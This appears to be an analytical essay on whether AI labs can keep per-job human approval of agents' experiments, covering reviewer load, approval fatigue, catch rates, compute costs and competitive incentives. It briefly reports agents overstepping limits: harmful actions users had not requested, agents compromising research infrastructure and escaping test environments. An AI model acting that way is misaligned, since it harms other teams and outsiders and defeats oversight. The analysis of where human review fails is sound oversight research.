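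Batching can raise the limit more than pooling can, and without new staff, because the reviewer has to understand the experiment only once for a set of related jobs. Suppose the reviewer spends eight of the ten minutes understanding the experiment and two checking the particular job's settings. A batch of ten jobs then takes 28 minutes instead of 100, and the limit rises from 12 agent-workdays to about 43. The limit cannot exceed 60, even with very large batches, because each job still needs two minutes of checking.

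The gain from batching depends on how similar the jobs are. If understanding the experiment takes two minutes and checking each job takes eight, batches of ten raise the limit from 12 to less than 15. Batching works best for jobs such as a comparison of fifty learning rates, which share all their code and differ in one number. It also turns a burst of fifty requests into one, which removes much of the delay that bursts cause.

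Collecting unrelated jobs into batches saves much less and adds a delay. If a researcher's agents submitted all their requests during the day, they would take about three and a half working hours to produce ten, at October's running time and four jobs per agent-workday, and the first job would have to wait for the other nine.

Many experiments also can't be batched for approval because each depends on the result of the last. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. A person can't review the tenth version in advance because Claude writes it only after timing the ninth. Approving the whole sequence at the start would mean approving a small budget instead of individual jobs.

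## How careful human approval remains under heavy load

Reviewers who fall behind can also keep up by spending less time on each job. At October's 5.7 agent-workdays and four jobs per agent-workday, a researcher has about 23 jobs to approve. With one hour a day for reviews, that leaves 2.6 minutes for each. At that pace no backlog builds up and a person still approves every job before it starts, but that person notices less.

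Reviewers can become careless out of habit as well as hurry. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. With more reviewers, each would have more time per request, but they might still develop approval fatigue, since each would see a long run of harmless requests.

### What a faster review misses

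Suppose 1 job in 500 is bad, meaning a well-informed person would stop it. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 80% of the bad jobs when spending ten minutes on each job, and 20% when spending one minute. All three figures are assumptions, because no lab has published such data. The table shows the results for a reviewer who works eight hours a day and never stops a good job.

| | Ten minutes per job | One minute per job |
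|---|---|---|
| Jobs reviewed per day | 48 | 480 |
| Bad jobs caught | One every 13 days | One every 5 days |
| Bad jobs that start anyway | One every 52 days | Three every 4 days |
| Chance that an approved job is bad | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 625 |
| Share of jobs approved | 99.84% | 99.96% |

Bad jobs start 40 times as often at the faster pace because there are ten times as many jobs and the reviewer misses four times the share of bad ones. Without any review, 1 in 500 jobs would be bad, so a one-minute approval provides very little information about a job.

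A hurried reviewer can have good reason to skim. If 480 jobs arrive in a day, skimming them all catches 20% of the bad ones, while carefully reading 48 picked at random catches only 8%. Careful reading catches more only if the lab can pick 48 jobs that include over a quarter of the bad ones. Whether a job can change shared data or reach the internet is probably a better guide for picking them than its size.

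The last row of the table shows why it is hard to tell how well approval is working. Both reviewers approve almost everything, and either might go a week without refusing a job, so the approval log hardly distinguishes them. To measure the catch rate, a lab would have to submit requests it knows are bad and count how many the reviewer refuses.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A person who approves one job a minute reaches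 fifty in under an hour. If reviewers caught 5% of bad jobs, an approved job in the example would have a 1 in 526 chance of being bad, which is hardly better than with no review.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so a researcher guarding a real cluster would presumably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Some of the decline within sessions may also reflect which testers reached fifty prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with a monitor, an automated system that checks agents' actions, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, real users would have to block about six times as large a share of these commands as the testers did to reach the 80% assumed for a careful review.

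In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, but careful people would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. The rejection rate for the plans of work that Claude presents for approval is more informative. It is 39%, so the same people can evidently be critical when they have something to judge. Part of the difference must be that a plan can be harmless and still not what the user wanted. Even so, the difference suggests that a researcher will think harder about the plan of an experiment than about one of the many runs within it.

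By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. This isn't necessarily careless. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai leaves all coding to the automated check because constant approving is tedious, but still reads each code review that Claude writes before it goes to another team. This in effect reserves Kai's limited attention for work where mistakes affect other people.

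Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work. Even so, some serious harmful actions got past users who were supposed to approve each step.

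### Code review at a company that doubled its output

A longer record of people reviewing real work comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached the target ten months later. Because the company had also gained developers, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

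The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

The amount of careful review per person thus stayed nearly constant. Across the company, the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose about 1.7 times (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), not much faster than the number of reviewers. The rest of the extra volume got a silent approval or no human review. Some silent approvals surely followed a close reading that found nothing wrong, but it is unlikely that the number of changes that deserved a comment grew only about as fast as the staff.

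Reviews seem to have become thinner because of the volume of changes, not because reviewers trusted AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if thinner review did harm. Developers also didn't open unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. This is the best evidence against worrying about hurried approval, because it comes from many months of real work, in which harm had ample opportunity to appear if the lost review comments had been essential.

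The result is harder to interpret because AI reviewers took over much of the checking, with their coverage rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The lost human comments may have mattered little, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out harm, since many defects, incidents and maintenance problems don't lead to a reversal.

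Reversals are also a poor measure of rare, serious mistakes. In the example above, bad jobs that start anyway rise from 0.04% to 0.16% of all jobs when reviews shrink from ten minutes to one. That increase of 0.12 percentage points would be very hard to see in a company's reversal rate, even if one of the extra failures was a disaster. The study is therefore reassuring about common, ordinary faults that developers can undo, but it provides much less evidence about rare harm that nobody can undo.

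### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and doses, and they override most of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina in 2020, of which physicians overrode 92.2%. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). In most cases, the physician went ahead with the prescription but claimed to be following the advice, though choosing a reason from a menu can also become a reflex.

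For a lab, it is more useful to know what makes people accept fewer alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, too few for much analysis, but about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

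The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Only six reminders were suitable for that second test, so it is weak evidence against habituation. But the main pattern suggests that how requests arrive matters as well as how much work a person has. If the same is true of job approvals, thirty near-identical requests from one experiment would reduce a reviewer's attention more than the total time spent reviewing them suggests, and batching them would help preserve that attention as well as shorten the queue. The study is observational, and clinicians who receive many reminders may differ from their colleagues in ways that weren't recorded.

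High override rates are not inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that physicians in Saudi Arabia accepted between 71% and 78% of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit, in a sample of 46,212 alerts. Acceptance also depends on the consequences of ignoring an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 0.99%. Fewer than 3% of the alerts were mandatory. Making every alert mandatory would probably cause more interruptions and might well reduce prescribers' respect for mandatory alerts.

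Approving jobs is harder than answering alerts in one way, because software raises an alert only when it finds a possible problem, while per-job approval produces a request for every job. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook the true ones. In the example, 499 of every 500 requests are effectively false alarms. Agents can add to these by asking for approvals they don't need, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for developers whose agents do this.

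### Judging an experiment from its description

The share of faults that reviewers catch has so far depended on their time and attention. Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to see some faults, especially when judging whether an experiment is worth running.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers reviewed fifteen proposals at a time, spending 90 minutes alone and then 60 minutes discussing disagreements with a partner. That is ten minutes per proposal, the same as the careful review assumed here. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion rose to 68%, counting only judgements made with strong confidence.

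The published test keeps 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On these pairs, other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model reached 60%. So people predict expert opinion better than models do, at least when the choice is fairly clear. A reviewer with a queue also has to judge less clear choices, so the 53% may be closer to what a lab would get from quick individual judgements of merit. But reviewers can presumably spot a terrible proposal more easily than they can rank two decent ones.

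From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 17% to one researcher having misread the proposal. More time would not settle the differences in expectations, but it should reduce misreading, which would presumably be much more common with only one minute. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the study's conditions allowed a considered opinion at all. That is a fair objection to using the study as a measure of researchers' best judgement, but it makes the study more relevant to approval under load.

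A reviewer can agree with experts and still be wrong. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had 25 researchers predict which of two published ideas had performed better, spending about nine minutes on each prediction. Over 45 pairs of ideas, the majority view of five experts was correct 48.9% of the time. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% or so expected from five people tossing coins. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower, but these results don't suggest that they could reliably pick the better idea. A model trained on past results got 64.4%, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% for a much smaller trained model on a different set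 of ideas, so automated reviewers may eventually make these predictions better than people do.

Agents may already be better than people at choosing some experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same research problems, with a separate agent to write the code, and scored them on the results they achieved. The best model needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt to reach the same score, although the uncertainty was wide (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). All eight tasks gave quick, clear feedback, which much research does not. On tasks with such feedback, a reviewer who refuses an agent's experiment because it looks unpromising may well be slowing the research.

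A description can also make a weak experiment look good. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published later, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and that this shortcut no longer works now that anyone can generate competent prose. A reviewer with one minute per job depends on such shortcuts. A reviewer who spends that minute on the agent's summary approves the job based on the agent's account of it, without seeing what the code does.

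None of these four studies tested whether people can spot an unsafe job. Part of that task is easier than what they tested, because a person can look up which dataset a program reads, which files it can delete and which addresses it can contact. The studies suggest that a lab should have its reviewers check those facts rather than guess whether the experiment will succeed.

### Whether hurried approval is better than none

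One view is that hurried approval is worse than no approval because it gives false assurance. A manager who sees that a person approved every job may assume the approvals were careful and that only 1 approved job in 2,500 is bad, when the true figure is 1 in 625. The manager might then drop another safeguard. Suppose the lab also checks running jobs and stops half of the bad ones before they do harm. Adding hurried approval reduces the share of bad jobs that get through from 50% to 40%, if the two work independently. But if the lab drops the check because people are already approving every job, 80% get through. In general, one-minute approval does more harm than good if it leads the lab to give up a safeguard that would have caught more than 20% of the bad jobs.

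The opposing view is that even hurried approval deters careless requests, records who was responsible and catches gross errors. Medicine offers some support. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* cites reductions of up to 81% in medication errors in hospitals that use decision-support software, even though clinicians can override more than 90% of its alerts. But *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the benefit to patients of drug interaction checks as unproven.

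Catching gross errors is the strongest of the three arguments, although most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous commands, which were gross errors. In the example, the hurried reviewer catches one bad job for every 2,500 reviewed, which takes about 42 hours. The careful reviewer needs about 104 hours per catch. Forty-two hours is too long to spend stopping a wasted run of a few hundred GPU-hours, but it is worthwhile if the typical bad job would have destroyed a month of work.

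The case for deterrence seems weaker. A researcher may hold back a doubtful job if a colleague will review it, but not for long if the colleague approves 99.96% of requests. An approval log does help investigators assign responsibility, because it records who approved each job. But the lab could get much the same record without making any job wait, by logging who started each agent and what that person asked it to do. It is also somewhat unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for one of 480 approvals in a day when the lab allowed a minute for each.

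Which view is right for a lab depends mainly on how many planted bad jobs its reviewers catch at their usual pace, and on which other safeguards it has relaxed because a person approves every job. The lab can find out both. If its reviewers catch only about 5% of the planted jobs, as the testers did late in a session, the lab should treat its jobs as unreviewed when it decides what other protection they need.

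## What waiting for approval costs a lab and who gains from removing it

Approving a job takes a reviewer's time and delays the job, and the delay can cost far more than the review. Chips may sit idle, agents and researchers may have nothing to do, and the lab may get its results later than a competitor. These losses differ greatly in size. Idle chips appear to be the largest loss, but they are also the easiest to avoid.

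### Idle chips

Suppose a team has reserved 1,000 chips for a training run, and the run waits three hours for approval. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, the idle chips cost $7,500. If the reviewer's time costs the lab $500 an hour, a ten-minute review costs about $83, so the wait costs 90 times as much as the review.

Compared with rental prices, $2.50 seems reasonable, if a little low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. For rental without a long contract, Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 and cites a market median near $3.39. The example is probably closest to renting a block of chips paid for in advance. Amazon charges $5.97 per chip per hour for this, according to IntuitionLabs'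 *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The three-hour wait costs about $7,000 at the March contract price and about $18,000 at Amazon's price, both far more than the review costs.

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, an hour of the reviewer's time costs as much as 200 GPU-hours, so a ten-minute review costs as much as about 33 GPU-hours. A three-hour wait for approval costs more than the review if the job has at least 12 chips reserved and idle. For a job with one reserved chip, the wait costs $7.50, much less than the review.

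These numbers support hiring reviewers at least as much as they support dropping approval. Suppose three of these 1,000-chip jobs arrive per hour, at random. In the queueing model above, one reviewer would be busy half the time, and the mean time to a decision would be 20 minutes. On average, one job would be waiting or under review at any moment, at a cost of $2,500 an hour in idle chips. A second reviewer would cut the mean time to just under 11 minutes and the idle cost to about $1,330 an hour, saving about $1,170 an hour for $500. A third would save only about $75 an hour more. If chips really stood idle during approval, it would be worth paying for two reviewers, even though each would be busy only a quarter of the time.

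### When other jobs fill the cluster

The main objection to this calculation is that the chips usually don't stand idle. A scheduler normally gives free chips to the next job that is ready to run, so if there is always another job, waiting for approval wastes no chips. The lab just runs its experiments in a different order, and its only loss comes from getting the delayed result later.

Labs probably have other jobs ready to run most of the time while one waits for approval. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman has stressed the scarcity of compute in several interviews. SemiAnalysis found that short-term rental capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers would not give up their capacity despite higher prices. A company that can't get enough chips is unlikely to leave many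 of them idle.

Approval can also happen while the job is in the scheduler's queue. If the job would have queued for four hours anyway, a three-hour approval adds nothing. When both times vary at random, as review times do in the simple queueing model, the average delay that approval adds is

a² ÷ (a + q),

where a is the mean time to approval and q the mean time in the scheduler's queue. With a mean approval time of 100 minutes, approval adds about 36 minutes to a job that would have queued for three hours on average, and 83 minutes to one that would have queued for 20. The lab has to set up the scheduler for this. By default, Slurm doesn't let a held job gain priority as it ages, so a job that waited three hours for approval would then start near the back of the queue.

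This works best for large jobs. Small jobs can often start within minutes, so approval delays them by nearly as long as the approval takes. But they use few chips, so the lab mainly loses the time of whoever needs the result.

Waiting for approval can still leave chips idle. An agent may hold a set of chips while it runs one experiment after another, and the whole set then goes unused during each wait. A scheduler may also have to clear thousands of chips before a very large run can start, and those chips would sit idle if the run still needed approval. The lab can avoid this by getting the run approved before the clearing begins, which should be easy because people plan such runs well in advance.

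A shortage of reviewers is unlikely to leave a whole cluster short of approved work while the lab has large jobs to run. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. Jobs in the example funnel averaged about 10,300 GPU-hours, because a few large runs took nearly all the compute. At that average, about 234 approvals a day would keep the cluster full, which five reviewers could handle at ten minutes per job. If every job used 100 GPU-hours, the lab would need 24,000 approvals a day and 500 reviewers. Reviewers who fall behind can therefore keep the chips busy by approving the largest jobs first. The lab then runs fewer small experiments, which is a loss because new ideas start there.

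### The restrictions on Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's account of its restrictions on Astra is the best public evidence on whether other work uses the GPUs that restricted work leaves free. Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their GPU allocation in a week, but a 17.2% rise in the allocation for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

These three figures also imply how large each group was. If A is the original allocation to Astra-class models and O the allocation to all others, then

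0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so O was about 2.9 times A. Out of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, about 25 were working on Astra-class models before the restrictions. About 15 of those stopped, and about 13 chips' worth of extra work on other models took their place. Total allocation fell by only about 2%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the figures show that compute moved rather than stopped, although looking only at Astra would suggest that the restrictions stopped more than half of the research. If approval delays only some jobs, it will probably leave few chips idle too.

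But the chips could be used for other work only because the restrictions covered one class of model. A few weeks earlier, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI had temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute declined sharply while teams adapted their work. When a control covers a service that everyone depends on, teams have little unaffected work to switch to. Requiring approval for each job would fall somewhere between these cases, because it would affect all work but approved jobs could still fill the cluster.

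Some of the August shift may have had other causes. Most of the Astra compute between July 20 and August 6 went to tests of safety and security improvements, and part of the drop may reflect the end of those tests. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models had just finished, so some of the rise elsewhere could be paused work starting again. The comparison covers a single week and only reinforcement learning. OpenAI writes only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution".

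Allocated chips are also a poor measure of research. Researchers presumably had a reason to use Astra while they could. If a GPU-hour on the other models were worth half as much to the lab's research as one on Astra, the shift would have reduced the value of the work by about 14%, not 2%. OpenAI has not published anything that would show the true ratio. The figures are good evidence that a partial control leaves few chips idle, but hardly any evidence of how much it slows progress.

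### Idle agents and researchers

An agent waiting for approval costs almost nothing, because it generates no text and the chips that run it can serve other agents. Meanwhile, its researcher can start another agent on another task or do something else, though not always well, because switching tasks takes some effort.

The delay is harder to avoid when an agent needs each result before it can design the next experiment. If each of n experiments waits a time w for approval and then runs for a time e, the whole sequence takes n × (e + w), which is 1 + w/e times as long as it would take without approval. The table shows this factor for two of the mean times to a decision from the queueing model.

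| Length of each run | 20 minutes to a decision | 100 minutes to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 2 hours | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 hours | 1.03 | 1.2 |

Twenty 15-minute runs, done one after another, take five hours without approval. With a 20-minute wait before each, they take 11 hours 40 minutes, and with a 100-minute wait, more than 38 hours. Other people's jobs can keep the cluster busy during the wait, but they don't produce the result the agent needs. Approval waits most affect long sequences of short experiments, which agents are well suited to running.

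Approval delays are longer at night. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, compares software development with agents to a factory that runs several shifts a day on expensive machinery. An agent that needs approval at 7 p.m. will usually get it the next morning, so a series of experiments that each depend on the previous one may advance by only one step overnight.

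### What researchers spend on agents and would give up for them

The pressure to avoid such delays grows with the value of the agents' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that median agent use at OpenAI in October was worth $2,400 per researcher per day, up 62% from September. For researchers at the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000, up 105%. Both figures are based on API list prices, the rates that outside customers pay.

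Tunguz puts the median at $14 in late March, and by mid-August it was just over $600. It then doubled twice in about two months, from August to October, which fits well with the pace Emberson estimates from OpenAI's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Approval requests have probably not grown nearly as fast. The value of median use quadrupled between August and October, while average running time grew about 1.8 times. OpenAI notes that switching to more expensive models can raise the figures, as can changes in how the models behave. A more expensive model makes each hour of an agent's work more valuable, at least if the lab chooses its models sensibly, but it doesn't necessarily launch more jobs.

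The spending figures imply that agent use averaged at least $3,260 per researcher per day, since a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 and the next four tenths at least $2,400. Under the earlier assumptions, approving every job would take 3.8 hours of each researcher's day, or $1,900 at $500 an hour. A single review looks very cheap next to 1,000 idle chips, but reviewing every small job could cost more than half as much as the average agent use, if that average is close to its minimum. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, so approval would cost even more relative to what it actually spends on agents.

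OpenAI also asked 101 researchers what they would give up for access to frontier agents. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent to this hypothetical question would accept a team 40% smaller in return for three months with the agents. EconoTimes adds that the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep them.

Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without. But 3.8 hours of approvals is 47.5% of an eight-hour day, so ten people who had to approve every job would have as much time left for research as about five people, which is fewer than six. On these assumptions, the median respondent would rather have no agents than October's number of agents with per-job approval. In practice, such a team would run fewer agents or stop approving each job, and most teams would probably prefer to stop approving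 each job.

The compute answer supports a more relaxed view. A team that would give up 30% of its compute to keep its agents could lose, say, 5% to approval delays and still be far better off than without agents. A lab that could use agents only with approval should therefore accept quite large losses from it. But labs can use agents without approval, so they compare the losses from approval with what it prevents, not with the much larger value of the agents.

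Neither answer is a very reliable measurement. Respondents did not have to dismiss anyone, and a team can get through three months without colleagues it would need over three years. The survey also asked about agents as a whole, when it would have been more useful here to ask how much less they would be worth if a person had to approve their jobs.

### Later results in a race

Approval can delay a lab's results even if no chip or person is ever idle. If it slows all research by 5%, after a year the lab will be about 18 days behind where it would otherwise have been.

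If a lab's rate of progress depends only on how advanced its models already are, and approval reduces that rate by a constant share s, then at time t the lab is as far along as it would have been at time (1 − s) × t without approval. The lag is therefore s × t, or 18 days after a year if s = 5%. This holds even if better models speed up the research that leads to the next ones. People often worry that this feedback will make such a lag compound. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, argues that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could widen a lead in this way.

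Feedback changes how much 18 days matter. A competitor that is 18 days ahead has a slightly better product if models improve slowly, but if they double some important ability every two months, its model is about 23% better on that measure. The share s may also rise over time, for example because agents multiply faster than reviewers, and the lag would then grow faster than a model with constant s predicts.

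It is hard to say whether a lag of a few weeks costs a lab much money. It could matter a lot when two companies are about to release similar models, and hardly at all when one is already six months ahead. Executives don't know in advance which situation they will be in, so they have reason to prefer being early.

### Approval as a game between two labs

A small game with invented numbers shows how competition can lead labs to drop a safeguard that both would prefer to keep. Two labs each decide whether to keep per-job approval. Each lab's research is worth 10. Keeping approval lowers a lab's payoff by 1 through labour and delay. If only one lab drops approval, it gets ahead and takes 3 from the other. Each lab that drops approval also causes an expected harm of 2 to itself and 2 to its competitor, perhaps because the public comes to distrust both. Each cell gives Lab A's payoff, then Lab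 B's.

| | Lab B keeps approval | Lab B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps approval | 9, 9 | 4, 11 |
| Lab A drops approval | 11, 4 | 6, 6 |

Each lab gets 2 more by dropping approval, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and get 6 each, though they would have got 9 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

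The result depends on the numbers. Call the cost of approval c, the gain from getting ahead g, the harm to the lab itself h and the harm to its competitor s. Each lab does better by dropping approval if

h < c + g,

and both are worse off when both drop it if

h + s > c.

The dilemma exists only when both conditions hold. If a lab expected to suffer a harm of 5 from its own unapproved jobs instead of 2, it would keep requiring approval whatever its competitor did. Lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the lab's own systems all raise h.

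A small g has the same effect. If jobs can be approved while they queue, requiring approval gives a competitor little chance to get ahead. With g at 0.5 instead of 3, each lab would again keep approval out of self-interest. The August figures make a small g somewhat more plausible, though they concern chips rather than progress.

For jobs that can do very little damage, the second condition fails instead. If the total harm from dropping approval is less than the cost of approval, both labs are right to drop it, and there is no dilemma. This could easily be true of many small experiments in a well-isolated environment. When a lab complains about competitive pressure to stop requiring approval for them, that pressure may be pushing it toward a good decision.

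The labs also make this choice repeatedly, which can support cooperation. Suppose they choose once a month, value each month 90% as much as the one before, and drop approval for good if they discover that a competitor has dropped it. A lab that secretly drops approval gets 11 a month instead of 9 until the other finds out, and 6 a month after that. With these numbers, keeping approval is the better choice if discovery would take eight months or less.

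It is unclear whether it would take that long. A lab can drop the rule without changing anything that outsiders see. Employees talk to each other and change jobs, so a complete change of policy would probably become known within months, but a gradual one, in which people approve more and more jobs without reading them, might never become known. With five labs instead of two, one lab that doesn't cooperate is enough to put pressure on the rest.

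The game also assumes that each lab sees its lead as a private benefit, but some executives see it as a benefit to everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular. It may still be right, since defensive systems could matter a great deal. But a lab that believes its lead makes the world safer will put a high value on g, and it may drop approval even if it cares about the harm to others.

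### Who gains and who bears the risk

Within a lab, researchers gain most directly from removing approval, because they get results sooner and no longer spend hours reading settings files. Those who use agents most gain far more than the rest. Tunguz describes peer pressure among researchers to keep their agents running, which would make a queue of unanswered approval requests embarrassing as well as slow.

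Team leads gain because their teams produce more without hiring. They can also see the hours their own staff spend reviewing jobs, while the benefit, a bad job that never ran, doesn't appear in any report on the team's progress. Executives gain speed relative to other labs, but they have more to lose than researchers do, because a serious incident can lead to lawsuits and new restrictions for the whole company. Executives and the security staff who report to them are the people inside a lab most likely to want to keep approval for some jobs.

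Much of the risk falls on people who have little say in the decision. The media company Every reports that OpenAI's engineers can ship code ten or even a hundred times faster than before AI, and product managers and other staff also use Codex to submit code that runs on internal systems. It contrasts their excitement with the position of the engineers who must keep those systems working. If a faulty job fills a shared disk, its owner loses one experiment, but the infrastructure team may lose a night's sleep and other teams may lose a day's work. People outside the company can also suffer. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

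The earlier assumptions allow a rough estimate of the size of this mismatch. The careful reviewer in the earlier example has to review 625 jobs to stop one bad one, which costs about $52,000 at $83 per review. If waiting costs nothing else, careful approval is worthwhile for the lab when the average bad job would do more than $52,000 of damage. If each review also left 1,000 chips idle for three hours, the damage would have to exceed $4.7 million. The case for careful approval therefore depends heavily on whether the chips have other work.

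A researcher who pays the full cost of reviewing jobs but expects to bear only 5% of the harm will want to keep human approval only if the average bad job would do more than about $1 million of damage. If the damage would be between $52,000 and $1 million, that researcher would drop approval even though the lab as a whole would lose by it. The lab's executives have a similar incentive whenever most of the damage would fall on people outside the company.

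## What research speedup would make per-job approval unworkable

Faster research makes per-job approval harder to sustain. If approval takes as long as before, the wait takes up a larger share of a shorter research cycle. A faster lab may also send its reviewers more jobs. The speedup at which the delay or the workload becomes unworkable depends partly on how fast research already is.

### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

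The best measurement is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

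AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of progress at its old pace each year. The old pace was already fast. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, and most of METR's baseline period comes after that.

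The estimate depends a good deal on which models it includes. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

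The same scores could also reflect a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, suggested that the model may have scored so well because it was unusually large, in which case progress might slow again. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. The distinction matters for approval because a steeper slope suggests that research itself has sped up, whereas a larger model raises the scores once without making research faster.

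METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 on its own. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3.

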